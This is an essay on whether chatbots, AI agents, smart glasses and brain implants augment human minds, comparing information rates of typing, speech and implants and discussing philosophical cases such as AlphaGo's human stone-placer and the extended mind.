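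The phone's rating for information flow is debatable because Heersmink lists websites among one-way sources. It still rates medium, because people usually reword their searches after seeing the results. The agent rates low because, although it may exchange huge amounts of data with websites, it exchanges only a few instructions and a final result with its owner. It also rates low on reliability, because its answer arrives in the evening even if the owner needs it at noon, and on durability, because the job in this case lasts only one day.

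The relay implant needs power and a connection, like a phone, but it rates high on reliability because its owner always has it with her and can use it when her hands are full. The ease rating is for an owner who has practised using it. Trust is rated medium, assuming the answers reach her as words she recognises as the model's. It would be high if they felt like memories. Fit is also medium, because the software that reads her brain signals has to learn her patterns, even if the model itself isn't adapted to her.

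Trust is hard to rate for the glasses, because a wearer who has no time to check a suggestion may ignore it rather than accept it. Ease is only medium because unwanted remarks take attention. The agent's owner can ignore it while it works, but she must give it careful instructions beforehand and may have a long report to check afterward. She can judge the conclusions more easily than the hundreds of steps behind them, so trust and intelligibility are both medium.

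Intelligibility here means only that the user understands the words, so the chat scores high even if she doesn't know why the model chose them. Change in the user includes what she learns, as it does in Heersmink's own examples, so the rating would be low for someone who only copied the chat's answers.

In the table, the personalised chat scores higher than the relay implant on information flow, fit and change in the user, while the implant scores higher on reliability, durability and ease. The chat's advantages come from the model's memory and the user's habits, neither of which depends on where the device is. The chat would lose those advantages if the implant's owner connected it to the same personalised model and argued with the model just as often. Even the notebook scores higher than the implant on trust and fit, since its owner wrote everything in it herself.

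Adding the ratings into a single score requires weights, and the right weights depend on what someone wants to know. A paramedic might care most about reliability, and a novelist about fit. With equal weights, and low counted as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the notebook, the chat and the relay implant score 19 each, though this tie is an accident of these particular ratings. Counting reliability twice puts the implant first of the three, with 22 against 21 for each of the others, while counting fit twice puts it last, with 21 against 22.

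### Smart glasses on sale now

Smart glasses with built-in AI assistants fall between phones and implants. The first models from Samsung and Google go on sale in the United States and South Korea on 10 December 2026, according to Kiến Thức's *Google và Samsung phát triển kính thông minh Gemini*. El Español's *Samsung y Google lanzan sus primeras gafas inteligentes con Android XR* (2026) describes them as weighing about 41 grams, with a camera, microphones and speakers but no display. The wearer talks to Gemini, Google's language model, which can translate conversations and signs in more than 70 languages, give walking directions and take notes from a whiteboard. A phone does the heaviest computing, and the glasses' battery lasts up to nine hours.

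Putting a model in glasses seems to affect how people use it. The reviewer in Engadget's *The first batch of Android XR smartglasses made me rethink my stance* rarely uses Gemini on a phone or laptop, where doing the job by hand is often faster. Gemini was much more useful on the glasses, because it could answer a text or give directions while the phone stayed in a pocket. This is one person's impression, but supporters of the continuity argument would expect it, since the same model helped more when it was easier to reach.

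Relatively few people own such glasses so far. EssilorLuxottica, the maker of Ray-Bans, sold over 7 million pairs of the smart glasses it produces with Meta in 2025, and about 9 million since October 2023, according to UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025*. The research firm IDC forecast sales of around 16 million pairs across all brands in 2026, according to Mint's *Meta is the winner in smart glasses*. The 9 million sold and the 16 million forecast add up to about 25 million pairs, or roughly one for every fifty weekly ChatGPT users.

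Worldwide shipments of AI glasses in the first half of 2026 were 263% higher than a year earlier, according to Horne's *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (2026). About 96% of the glasses shipped had no display, so wearers receive advice only by voice. Growth may have slowed since then. EssilorLuxottica's revenue from wearables, which include hearing glasses, rose 20%, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects wearable AI to eventually replace smartphones as the main way people use technology, according to Boston 25 News' *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent*.

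### Advice that comes unasked

Most of what these glasses do starts with a request. The Samsung and Google assistant gets access to the camera and microphones when the wearer calls it. Meta describes its AI agent, Muse, as proactive, and promises in *The Biggest News From Connect 2026* (2026) to bring it to the company's glasses within months. But in the main example, the wearer still begins by saying the agent's name. Muse can then act on whatever she is looking at, such as a list of school supplies.

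Software that helps without being asked is an old idea. Bostrom and Sandberg describe "remembrance agents" from 1996, which searched a person's files and emails and suggested documents relevant to what she was doing. They compare this to a vastly extended associative memory, since people's own memories also come to mind unprompted.

Some kinds of help from a device are useful only if the person doesn't have to ask for them. In *The Mind Bleeds Into the World*, the philosopher David Chalmers says he is not very good at recognising faces and looks forward to glasses that will identify the person in front of him. He thinks AI will start to become an extension of his mind at that point. Glasses that identified people only when asked would be of little use, because asking aloud for an acquaintance's name in front of them would be more awkward than forgetting it.

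But glasses can't offer a name or advice at the right moment unless their software is already processing much of what the wearer sees and hears, including people who never agreed to it. Privacy is a problem even for glasses that record only on command. Horne mentions a loophole that let wearers of Meta's glasses cover the recording light once recording had started.

Unasked advice also gives the user less say in what deserves attention. A chat user picks the question and can look back at it if it was a bad one, whereas a wearer sees only the suggestions the software displays. If it has warned her about three clauses in a contract, she may take silence about the fourth as approval, although the model may have missed a problem. A closer device can therefore make advice easier to receive while leaving its user with less control over her own thinking.

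Agents complicate the middle case further. Shanklin (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI agent is coming to its AI glasses*, gives the example of an assistant that books a flight while its owner is jogging. She contributes perhaps one sentence, and the agent does the rest. The glasses are as close to her brain as they would be when whispering a translation, but on Heersmink's dimensions this use is much more like leaving an agent on a laptop for the day.

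### Distance from the brain

Distance still helps in estimating surgical risk, how easily a device can be lost and how quickly its owner can use it. But distance alone doesn't distinguish between very different uses and devices, such as a chat and an agent on one laptop, or a relay implant and a memory implant.

Meta's glasses will soon provide another example. The company is adding software, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, that helps adults with mild to moderate hearing loss. The same pair could then work as a hearing aid during dinner and translate the menu. The glasses sit in the same place on the wearer's face for both uses, but the hearing software helps her take in what people are saying, while the language model supplies words she couldn't have produced.

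The physical distance between a person and a device also stays the same while their relationship develops. Heersmink calls an object entrenched when the person and the object have adapted to each other. Otto's notebook is his clearest case, because its entries suit only Otto and his daily routines have formed around them. This adaptation takes time, wherever the device is. A new implant is as close to its owner's brain on the day of the operation as it will ever be, but she may need weeks of practice before she can use it without thinking.

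## How much more an implant can carry than a phone

The usual reason for wanting a computer link inside the head is speed. In an August 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, the co-founder of the implant company Neuralink says that people are already cyborgs. He describes two layers in the brain, an older one that supplies desires and a newer one that thinks and plans, and counts phones and laptops as a third. He considers the connection to that third layer too slow. He says that an AI able to send terabits would find a conversation with a human "like talking to a tree", because a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a whole day.

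If a phone already makes its owner a cyborg, it is already augmenting her, and an implant would only speed up the connection. Musk therefore agrees with the people who count phones and chatbots as augmentation. His case for surgery needs three further claims:

1. People are slow at getting information out through their fingers and voices.
2. The body causes the delay, and thought itself is much faster.
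3. A faster link would make people more capable.

### Counting bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one option out of 32 equally likely ones conveys 5 bits, because five questions that each halve the options identify it. An information rate is the number of bits conveyed per second.

Mistakes lower the rate. Researchers often use this formula for a brain-computer interface that lets its user choose among options on a screen:

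*B* = log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂((1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1))

Here *B* is the number of bits per selection, *N* is the number of options, and *P* is the probability that the device selects the option the user meant. For 32 options and 90% accuracy, the three terms are:

- log₂ 32 = 5
- 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ −0.14
- 0.1 × log₂(0.1/31) ≈ −0.83

The total is about 4.0 bits per selection. One error in ten reduces the information by about a fifth, because the output doesn't show which selections were wrong. At one selection every two seconds, the user's rate is about 2 bits per second.

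The formula assumes that all options are equally likely, which is not true of letters in a sentence. After "the capital of Mongoli", almost anyone can guess the next letter. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry about 4.75 bits. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that a character in real English carries only about 1 bit.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use Shannon's estimate of about 1 bit per character and count five characters to a word, so 12 words per minute is 1 bit per second. The table applies this conversion to typing and speech. The figures for fast typing and speech come from their paper, the average typing speed from The New York Times (2024), and the phone typing speed from the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.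 For reading, Zheng and Meister give bits per second, which the table converts to words per minute at the same rate.

| Activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typing on a phone | 36 | 3 |
| Typing on a keyboard, average | 51 | 4 |
| Typing on a keyboard, fast | 120 | 10 |
| Speaking | 160 | 13 |
| Reading | About 340–540 | 28–45 |

Musk is right that people's output is slow. A home internet connection of 100 megabits per second is about 30 million times as fast as someone typing on a phone at 3 bits per second. But dictating to the phone raises that rate to 13 bits per second without surgery.

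These numbers are rough, so small differences between rates in the table don't mean much. Zheng and Meister also list a result from a study that estimated the information in speech differently. It gave 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages, three times Zheng and Meister's own figure for spoken English.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at Caltech, doubt that the body is what slows people down. They estimate that nearly every kind of human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that you can think of this rate as the number of yes-or-no decisions a person can make in a second.

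They used existing measurements from most of a century instead of running new experiments. For each task, they asked how many different outcomes a person could have produced in the time it took. They ignored variations that don't affect the outcome, such as how hard a typist hits the keys.

A fast typist produces 10 bits per second, but her fingers might be limiting that rate. To check, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. These competitors tend to spend about as long looking as turning. If their hands were much slower than their minds, turning should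 take far longer than looking.

Memory contests give similar results. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and the record for memorising strings of ones and zeros works out at 5 bits per second. Professional video gamers also came out at 10. Zheng had expected them to be faster because their fingers move so quickly, The New York Times reports, but they have fewer keys to choose from than a typist.

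The senses are much faster than this. Zheng and Meister calculate that the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit over a billion bits per second, and the brain discards nearly all of this information.

"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" uses the term "Musk illusion" for the belief that our inner life is much faster than what we can express. A person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, so she feels as though she could do them all at once, but in practice she does them one at a time. The paper predicts that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so he could use a telephone instead.

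"About 10" covers a wide range, though. Their table lists reading at up to 45 bits per second and recognising objects at up to 50. That spread is insignificant next to the megabit per second Musk has talked of reaching, which is 100,000 times their estimate, but it matters for more modest hopes. Someone who can read at 40 bits per second might be able to express herself somewhat faster than the 13 bits per second of speech if she didn't have to move her mouth.

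### Choosing and moving

Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that all the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the head. Experiments would have to determine how fast such a stream might be. Jiang doubts that it is faster by orders of magnitude, because brains evolved to control bodies and the brain's timing fits the speed of muscles.

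Jiang also explains how slow choices can produce complicated behaviour. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions per second about which face to turn, but each turn takes precise movements of many muscles, with constant corrections from touch and sight. Zheng and Meister count the decisions and leave out the movements.

In its reply to Zheng and Meister, the implant company Paradromics also counts movement, and estimates that coordinating the body's joints takes 465 bits per second. It says that implants should restore experience as well as function. Paradromics has an interest in large numbers because its business is high-capacity implants, but its figure is compatible with Zheng and Meister's lower one. Deciding to pick up a cup of tea takes only a few bits, far fewer than moving every joint so that the tea stays in the cup.

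The difference matters for a paralysed person with a robotic arm, because an implant with more capacity might let her control the arm more smoothly. A healthy person's nerves already provide this control. For communication, the company's own chief executive, Angle, doesn't suggest a much higher limit. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle puts perception and behaviour at under 50 bits per second across a wide range of mental tasks.

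If Zheng and Meister are right, an implant would give a healthy person nothing that a telephone doesn't. Jiang expects some real gains from skipping movements and reducing errors, then diminishing returns, because the user still has to decide what to say. Musk's numbers could be right only if thought ran many thousands of times faster than speech, and nobody has measured thought at anything like that speed.

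### What implant users achieve

The most thoroughly tested speech implant belongs to a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The man, called T15 in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026), has 256 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, the system shows his words on a screen and can read them out in a voice modelled on his old one. He used it at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words per minute, compared with about 6 on his previous head-controlled mouse.

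The system chooses from 125,000 words. Card and colleagues report a best accuracy of 99.2% when T15 repeated sentences from a screen. When he tried to say the sentences aloud, more than 99% of the words were right, at about 31 words per minute. Mouthing them silently was less tiring and faster, at about 50 words per minute, but less accurate, with 96.5% of the words right. In his own conversations, he rated 53% of sentences as completely correct at once and fixed another 13%, while about 8% were simply wrong.

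Other participants have been faster or have used different methods. One reached 78 words per minute, but a quarter of the words were wrong, according to the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*. This participant's system had a vocabulary of only 1,024 words.

A man known as T18, paralysed by a spinal cord injury, types by attempting 30 different finger movements. His speed rose from 30–40 characters per minute to 110, or about 22 words per minute, according to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*. The design of the decoding software didn't change during the study and its accuracy held steady, so practice probably accounts for much of the improvement. Some Neuralink participants have typed up to 40 words per minute by matching letters to ten imagined fingers, according to company figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026).

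These are enormous gains for people who have lost their speech or the use of their hands, but a healthy adult would communicate more slowly with such an implant than by speaking. T15's rate of 56 words per minute is 4.7 bits per second on the scale used above, slightly faster than an average typist and about a third of the rate of speech.

T15 and T18 have to attempt movements. Imagined speech doesn't require that, so it should benefit most if the body is the bottleneck. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* describes tests with three people who had trouble speaking. The system got 14% to 33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and 26% to 54% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two of the participants tried. For now, decoding imagined speech is much less accurate than decoding attempted movements, though the electrodes were in an area that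 controls movement, and other placements might work better.

### The cursor record

Neuralink's best result is for moving a cursor. Healthy people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second, according to the company's figures in Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). A participant called Nick passed 10 bits per second in his first week, and in October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32.

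At least one implant user has done better than an average healthy person on a task, but the task is narrow and the score isn't directly comparable with a typist's 10 bits per second. Tests of this kind ask the user to select squares on a grid and treat every square as equally likely, while the typist's figure allows for the predictability of English. If her letters were also treated as equally likely, she would score about 47 bits per second. Someone who used a cursor to pick letters at 10 bits per second, measured as in the grid test, would pick about two per second, or roughly 25 words per minute, which is slower than typing with thumbs.

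Which device scores higher can also depend on the size of the squares. On a grid of 196 small squares, T15 scored 2.9 bits per second with his implant and 0.8 with an eye tracker, a camera that follows his gaze. On a grid of 36 larger squares, he scored 1.7 with the implant and 2.6 with the eye tracker. A score in bits per second therefore reflects the person, the device and the task together.

### Who has an implant

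Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November, when it received permission for its first pivotal trial in the United States, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The implant is still experimental, and a pivotal trial is the large, late-stage trial a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. This one is for people with ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*).

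Neuralink's earlier trials, in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, test whether its implant can restore speech and let people control computers and robotic arms. According to Tesla Mag, the company says it has recorded no serious harm from the device. Some of the electrode threads in its first patient slipped out of place within weeks, and engineers had to change the software to give him back control of the cursor.

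Synchron, a competitor, places its device in a blood vessel in the brain, which avoids opening the skull but produces a weaker signal. Its first two trials included ten people with severe paralysis. Paradromics says its own device is 100 to 200 times as fast as Synchron's reported performance, which would put Synchron at one or two bits per second.

Paradromics advertises a rate of more than 200 bits per second for the implant it is developing to restore speech. This figure measures how much information the device can recover from brain activity each second, not how much a person chose to express. Jiang distinguishes between the capacity of an interface, the information that software can decode from it, and the smaller amount that a user means to express. Adding electrodes directly increases the capacity but may add little to what the user expresses.

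All these companies' trials are for people with paralysis or lost speech. Musk says in the interview that Neuralink aims to let these patients communicate faster than healthy people, and to give them "superpowers" in the same operation. Apart from the cursor scores, the published results are still well short of ordinary ability.

### The language model in the decoder

T15's system doesn't read finished sentences out of his brain. It works in stages:

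1. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is trying to make.
2. A simple language model, based on how often words follow one another, turns the sounds into several likely sentences.
3. When he stops, a large language model scores these candidates again to help choose the final sentence.

Both language models help because the brain signals are ambiguous and English is predictable. If a character could carry 4.75 bits but carries only 1, knowledge of English can supply nearly four-fifths of the information needed to identify it, and the signals have to supply only the rest.

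The same technique can partly make up for much worse signals. Meta used a magnetic scanner to record nine volunteers' brain activity from outside the head while they typed about 22,000 sentences, then fine-tuned large language models on the recordings to decode what they were typing. This required no surgery, but the scanner is far too big to wear.

Anyone who counts an implant as augmentation but a language model as a mere tool has to decide how to classify a device that combines them. T15's electrodes are in his brain, but his language models run on a cart of computers nearby. They could reply that his models only help to identify words he is already trying to say, whereas a chatbot composes sentences its user hasn't thought of. That difference is real, but it concerns what the model does, not where it is. By that standard, autocomplete on a phone would be grouped with T15's models rather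 than with chatbots.

A language model can also make errors harder to spot. T15 marked "we were to understand or figure out in that moment" as incorrect, although it reads like something a person might say. He rates every sentence, so he can catch such mistakes. Jiang thinks this kind of confirmation will matter more as implants improve, because they will also pick up words that a person considered but decided not to say.

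Prediction also makes words per minute a poor guide to how much a user communicates. If an implant's owner thinks of three words and a model expands them into a 200-word email, her words per minute will be high even though she chose only three words.

A simple version of the relay implant now exists. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that a participant in Neuralink's speech trial has used his implant to give orders to Grok, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a computer. The implant sends his requests but doesn't deliver answers to his brain. It is a prototype that one person has tried, and Neuralink has not published its speed or accuracy.

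### Getting the answer back

A full relay implant would have to write to the brain as well as read from it, and writing has gone less well. The best-known success is the cochlear implant. Implants in the eye have done much worse. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work, everyone who received one remained legally blind, and the main companies behind them went out of business. They recommend having a computer describe the scene aloud instead, since a few bits per second are enough to tell the user which people and objects are where.

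Neuralink's planned vision implant, Blindsight, would bypass the eye and stimulate the brain's visual area directly. The company has published results only from monkeys and has not yet implanted the device in a person, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. Musk hopes it will eventually let users see infrared and ultraviolet light, which would be an enhancement by almost any definition, but he says the first versions will have low resolution.

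Writing skills into the brain looks harder still. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to fit the second pianist's hands, muscles, hearing and way of correcting mistakes, all of which differ from the first pianist's. Stimulation might help her learn faster, but she would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether plain facts would be easier to transfer.

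Until writing to the brain improves, the owner of a relay implant will read the model's answers on a screen or listen to them, like everyone else. This works fairly well because reading is the fastest activity in the table.

### Whether speed makes people more capable

According to mdserruya in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, humans and bonobos have similar eyes and ears, and take in and put out information at effectively the same rate. A faster connection therefore isn't what makes humans better at chemistry. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that adding channels is enough by itself, but it doesn't show that speed never matters. Going from 6 words per minute to 56 changed T15's life, though a person who already speaks at 160 has much less to gain.

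An implant would save little time over a phone in a chat with a language model. Suppose a woman asks a question of 20 words and reads an answer of 500 words at 250 words per minute. Typing the question on her phone takes about 33 seconds, dictating it takes about 8, and reading the answer takes two minutes. An implant that sent the question instantly would save her 8 seconds out of 128 compared with dictation, or about 6%. She would still have to think of the question and decide whether to believe the answer.

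An implant could also work silently in a meeting, and it could save a second or two in a fast game, which might decide the result. These advantages matter to some people, though smart glasses and earbuds already offer a few of them, and none requires a megabit per second.

Musk says one benefit of slow communication is that people can say only a few things, so they have to work out which matter most. He expects people to become much wordier if their data rate rises. He still prefers the higher rate, just as people prefer computers with more memory even though programs have become bloated.

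Better AI also reduces how much a person needs to say. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed woman with a robotic exoskeleton who says "Siri: sip beer" and leaves the movements to the machine. An agent can do far more with one instruction. If a user gives it a 25-word instruction in the morning and it works for eight hours, she has sent it about 125 bits, or 0.004 bits per second of work. Even the fastest implant could save her only about nine seconds, the time it takes to dictate the instruction.

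## When the model does the work

Someone who gives an agent one instruction in the morning and collects a report in the evening has done very little of the work. The philosopher Sven Nyholm discusses an employee of the AI company DeepMind who did even less. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world champion, Lee Sedol, at Go by four games to one, and the employee placed the stones where the program recommended.

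Nyholm asks whether this man had in effect acquired the ability to beat Lee Sedol, which would make AlphaGo a form of human enhancement. It is hard to say no on the performance definition. Nyholm supposes that the man had at best a vague idea of how to play, so he would have lost every game unaided, and with the program he won four out of five. But he only carried out the program's moves, so anyone else could have taken his seat without changing the games.

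### An earbud and a locked room

Everyone at the public match knew that the moves came from AlphaGo. In Nyholm's variant, the man hears AlphaGo's recommendations through a small earbud that is hard to spot, so Lee Sedol might believe he is facing a human player stronger than himself. The chip user in the exam room, whom Lin and colleagues count as enhanced, also seems more capable because the device is hidden. Yet the man understands Go no better with the earbud than he did at the public match. The earbud only hides the source of the moves from the audience, which is a good reason not to judge enhancement by appearances.

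The example also poses a problem for the bodily definition. If a surgeon moved the earbud into the man's skull, the man would have a relay implant and the bodily definition would count him as augmented, but he still couldn't explain why any of his moves was good.

Nyholm's other case adapts the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules for combining Chinese characters. People outside post messages in Chinese, he looks up which characters to send back, and they take him for a native speaker. Searle used the story to argue that a computer could seem to understand a language without understanding anything. Nyholm replaces the rulebook with a program like ChatGPT. The man types in each message, prints the reply and posts it. The doubt is now about the user, who wouldn't understand Chinese even if the model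 understood it perfectly.

A traveller who translates with her phone is better placed than this man, even if they use the same software, because he doesn't know what either message means. She knows what she wants to say and can tell from the answer whether the translation worked.

### Acting as if

Nyholm ends up with four ways in which AI might enhance people:

1. It extends an individual's mind and so improves that person's cognitive abilities.
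2. It lets an individual behave as if she had better abilities, without improving the ones she has.
3. It extends the mind of an organised group, if such groups have minds.
4. It lets a group behave as if the group or its members had better abilities.

The man at the board and the man in the room fit the second description. Nyholm says that people like them have become, in certain respects, artificially intelligent. He has in mind Alan Turing's proposal to ask whether a machine can behave as if it thinks, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi's view that AI systems achieve goals without having any intelligence. Both ideas apply to a man who plays brilliant Go but barely knows the rules. Nyholm calls this a quasi-enhancement and doubts that it counts as human enhancement. He thinks real enhancement requires that a person's mind extend into the technology and that she can take credit for what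 she does with it.

The "as if" applies only to the ability. The result is real, as it was when Lee Sedol lost. A quasi-enhancement is enough for someone who only wants a letter translated. She notices that she lacks the ability when a friend asks why the letter uses one word rather than another, or when the next letter arrives and she is offline.

Nyholm finds it easier to believe that AI improves groups. A well-known reply to Searle is that the whole room understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Likewise, the man, the model and the people posting messages can together hold a conversation that was impossible before. The philosopher Christian List argues that any organised group is already something like an artificial intelligence, because its intelligent behaviour doesn't come from the natural intelligence of any one member. If he is right, the third and fourth possibilities are hard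 to tell apart. A law firm whose AI agents handle its contracts has become more capable in the only way a firm can, even if its lawyers are no cleverer than before.

### Systems that run by themselves

The man at the board consulted AlphaGo before every move, got an answer without effort and accepted it at once. He therefore met the main conditions for an extended mind better than most phone users do. Some philosophers sympathetic to the idea of an extended mind would still deny that AlphaGo was part of his, because it worked too independently of him.

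The philosopher Karina Vold contrasts a fully automated car with an app that needs continual input from its user. In her view, the more independently a system operates, the less sense it makes to treat it as an extension of anyone's mind. Chalmers, who proposed the extended mind with Clark, raised the same doubt about ChatGPT in a talk on language models. A program that writes a whole text from a prompt may be too independent to count as part of the person who typed the prompt.

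Chalmers has since expressed similar views. In a 2024 lecture he said that as social AI systems become more like agents, they "will decreasingly extend the mind", according to Robophilosophy's *Keynote by David Chalmers* (2024). In the abstract of his May 2026 talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the models people talk to as at least quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He thinks each one is best understood as a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation, rather than as the model itself or the hardware. Remembering its users makes a chatbot more like Otto's notebook, but if Chalmers is right, that memory also helps make it a separate quasi-agent.

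Vold's worry and Chalmers's differ slightly, because a machine can run without supervision and have no aims, as a washing machine does. A chatbot does nothing between messages, but its replies may still serve some aim of its own. An agent that works alone for a day raises both worries.

A defender of the extended mind can answer that brains work unsupervised too. A woman gives up on a crossword clue, goes for a walk, and the word comes to her. She didn't direct the process that produced it, but we still count the thought as hers. If running unattended doesn't exclude that process from her mind, the parity principle suggests that it can't exclude the AI agent either.

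This is a good answer to the simple version of the objection, but the cases differ in how much of the work reaches the person. The crossword solver's brain drew on everything else she knows, and she can usually see why the answer fits. AlphaGo evaluated an enormous number of positions, but the man received only the location of the next stone, which is at most about 8.5 bits of information because a Go board has 361 points. The agent's owner gets a longer report, but it also leaves out most of the work.

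### AI extenders

*AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) places uses of AI on a continuum. At one end, which the paper calls externalisation, a person hands a task over completely to an AI system. At the other, which it calls internalisation, she learns from the system until she no longer needs it. Extension lies between the two, where the task still requires both her and the system.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold use translation to illustrate the difference between externalising, internalising and extending. Someone who gives a program a whole novel and takes back a finished translation has externalised the job. If she studies the result and picks up some elegant solutions, she has internalised part of it. An extended translator knows a little of both languages and works with the program regularly. She learns which passages to leave to it and where it fails, and corrects sentences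 that make no sense. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect this pair to translate much better than either could alone. They describe the system's lack of autonomy as crucial, because otherwise the two would be collaborating.

Their definition of an extender also says what happens when it is gone. It is something outside the person, coupled to her so as to improve her thinking, and all of its positive effect, or more than all, disappears when she loses it. In terms of the three scores used earlier:

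- with the extender, *A* > *B*
- without it, *R* ≤ *B*

*R* falls below *B* if her own ability weakens from lack of use. A pure extender therefore raises performance but leaves no gain in capacity, and anything she learns from it counts as internalisation. Drugs are not extenders on this definition because they work inside the head, though Hernández-Orallo and Vold accept that they can be enhancements.

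The idea of an extender has an advantage over Otto's notebook as a model for chatbots, because users can doubt and correct an extender's output rather than accept it automatically. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes automatic acceptance as the main way teams of people and AI fail, and concludes that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended" by the classical conditions.

A chat can fall anywhere on the continuum. The woman who asks for a draft of a difficult letter, rejects half of it and rewrites the rest uses the model as an extender. If she pastes in a novel and asks for it in French, she has externalised the translation, even though she is typing in the same window. The day-long agent is externalised while it works alone. If its owner checked on it every half hour and redirected it, it would be more like a slow chat.

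The classification matters for ownership and blame. Hernández-Orallo and Vold think that whatever an extended person creates should belong to her alone, whereas collaborators might share ownership. They also point out that companies have a reason to describe their systems as extensions of the user, because this leaves the user responsible, for example when a doctor makes a mistake while using a diagnosis system. And they warn that a ban on autonomous weapons could lead someone to put a person in the loop just to evade it. Such a person might contribute as little as the man who placed AlphaGo's stones.

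### The hired expert

Suppose the agent's owner gives the same instruction to a human researcher, who spends a day comparing suppliers and hands her the same report. She will probably make a better decision, but nobody would say the researcher had made her cleverer. Similarly, a manager with good staff achieves more than one with bad staff but may be no brighter. It is hard to see why the agent should count as an improvement in her when the researcher doesn't.

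Hernández-Orallo and Vold treat these cases alike, because handing a process over to another person or system is not extension. Erler and Müller do too, in a story about Theodore, who wants his retirement savings invested well but doesn't want to learn how. They think he deserves no criticism for leaving most of the decisions to a trusted adviser, human or artificial, and accepting that his own investment skills will stay undeveloped.

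The comparison is less decisive than it appears, because a person could do the job of almost any device. Offices once employed people to do sums, and a secretary could remember the addresses in Otto's notebook. If a device stops being an augmentation whenever a human could do its job, calculators and notebooks aren't augmentations either. Supporters of the extended mind might also count the secretary as part of Otto's mind. Clark and Chalmers allow that other people can sometimes be part of someone's mind, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold give the examples of close couples and of a parent and child.

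The comparison to an employee works best when the employee does most of the thinking and the employer could be away. It fits the agent but not the notebook. A chat is more like phoning an expert who answers each question as it comes. People often say they thought a problem through with a colleague, and they seem to mean that they did part of the thinking themselves.

The UK Ministry of Defence's version of the performance definition requires science or technology, so it includes the agent but excludes a human researcher. This has the strange result that the agent's report augments the woman, while an identical report from a researcher would not. A defender can reply that "augmented" describes the cause of the improvement rather than a change in her. That is consistent, but it makes the word much less informative about the person.

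### Directing and checking

Managers would object that their job takes skill. They have to choose a worthwhile goal, describe it clearly enough for others to carry out, and notice when the result is wrong. Film directors get credit for films they neither act in nor shoot. The man at the Go board needed none of these skills, so he is a poor comparison for someone who uses agents well.

Some evidence suggests that people get better at directing models. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude, the company's language model, at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow tasks, and about 4 when the researchers also allowed for the model, country and type of use. Longer-term users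 were also more likely to go back and forth with the model on a task and less likely to simply hand it over.

Practice may not explain all of the difference. Early adopters may have been unusually skilled to begin with, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude and so dropped out of the comparison. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded.

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's staff, who use AI far more than most workers do. By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers were putting more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical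 knowledge and implementation.

Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that "meta-work", the researchers' term for setting up, directing and supervising AI systems, rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, so they were still far from independent. But the waiting doesn't show how much the person contributed, since approving a plan can take only a second.

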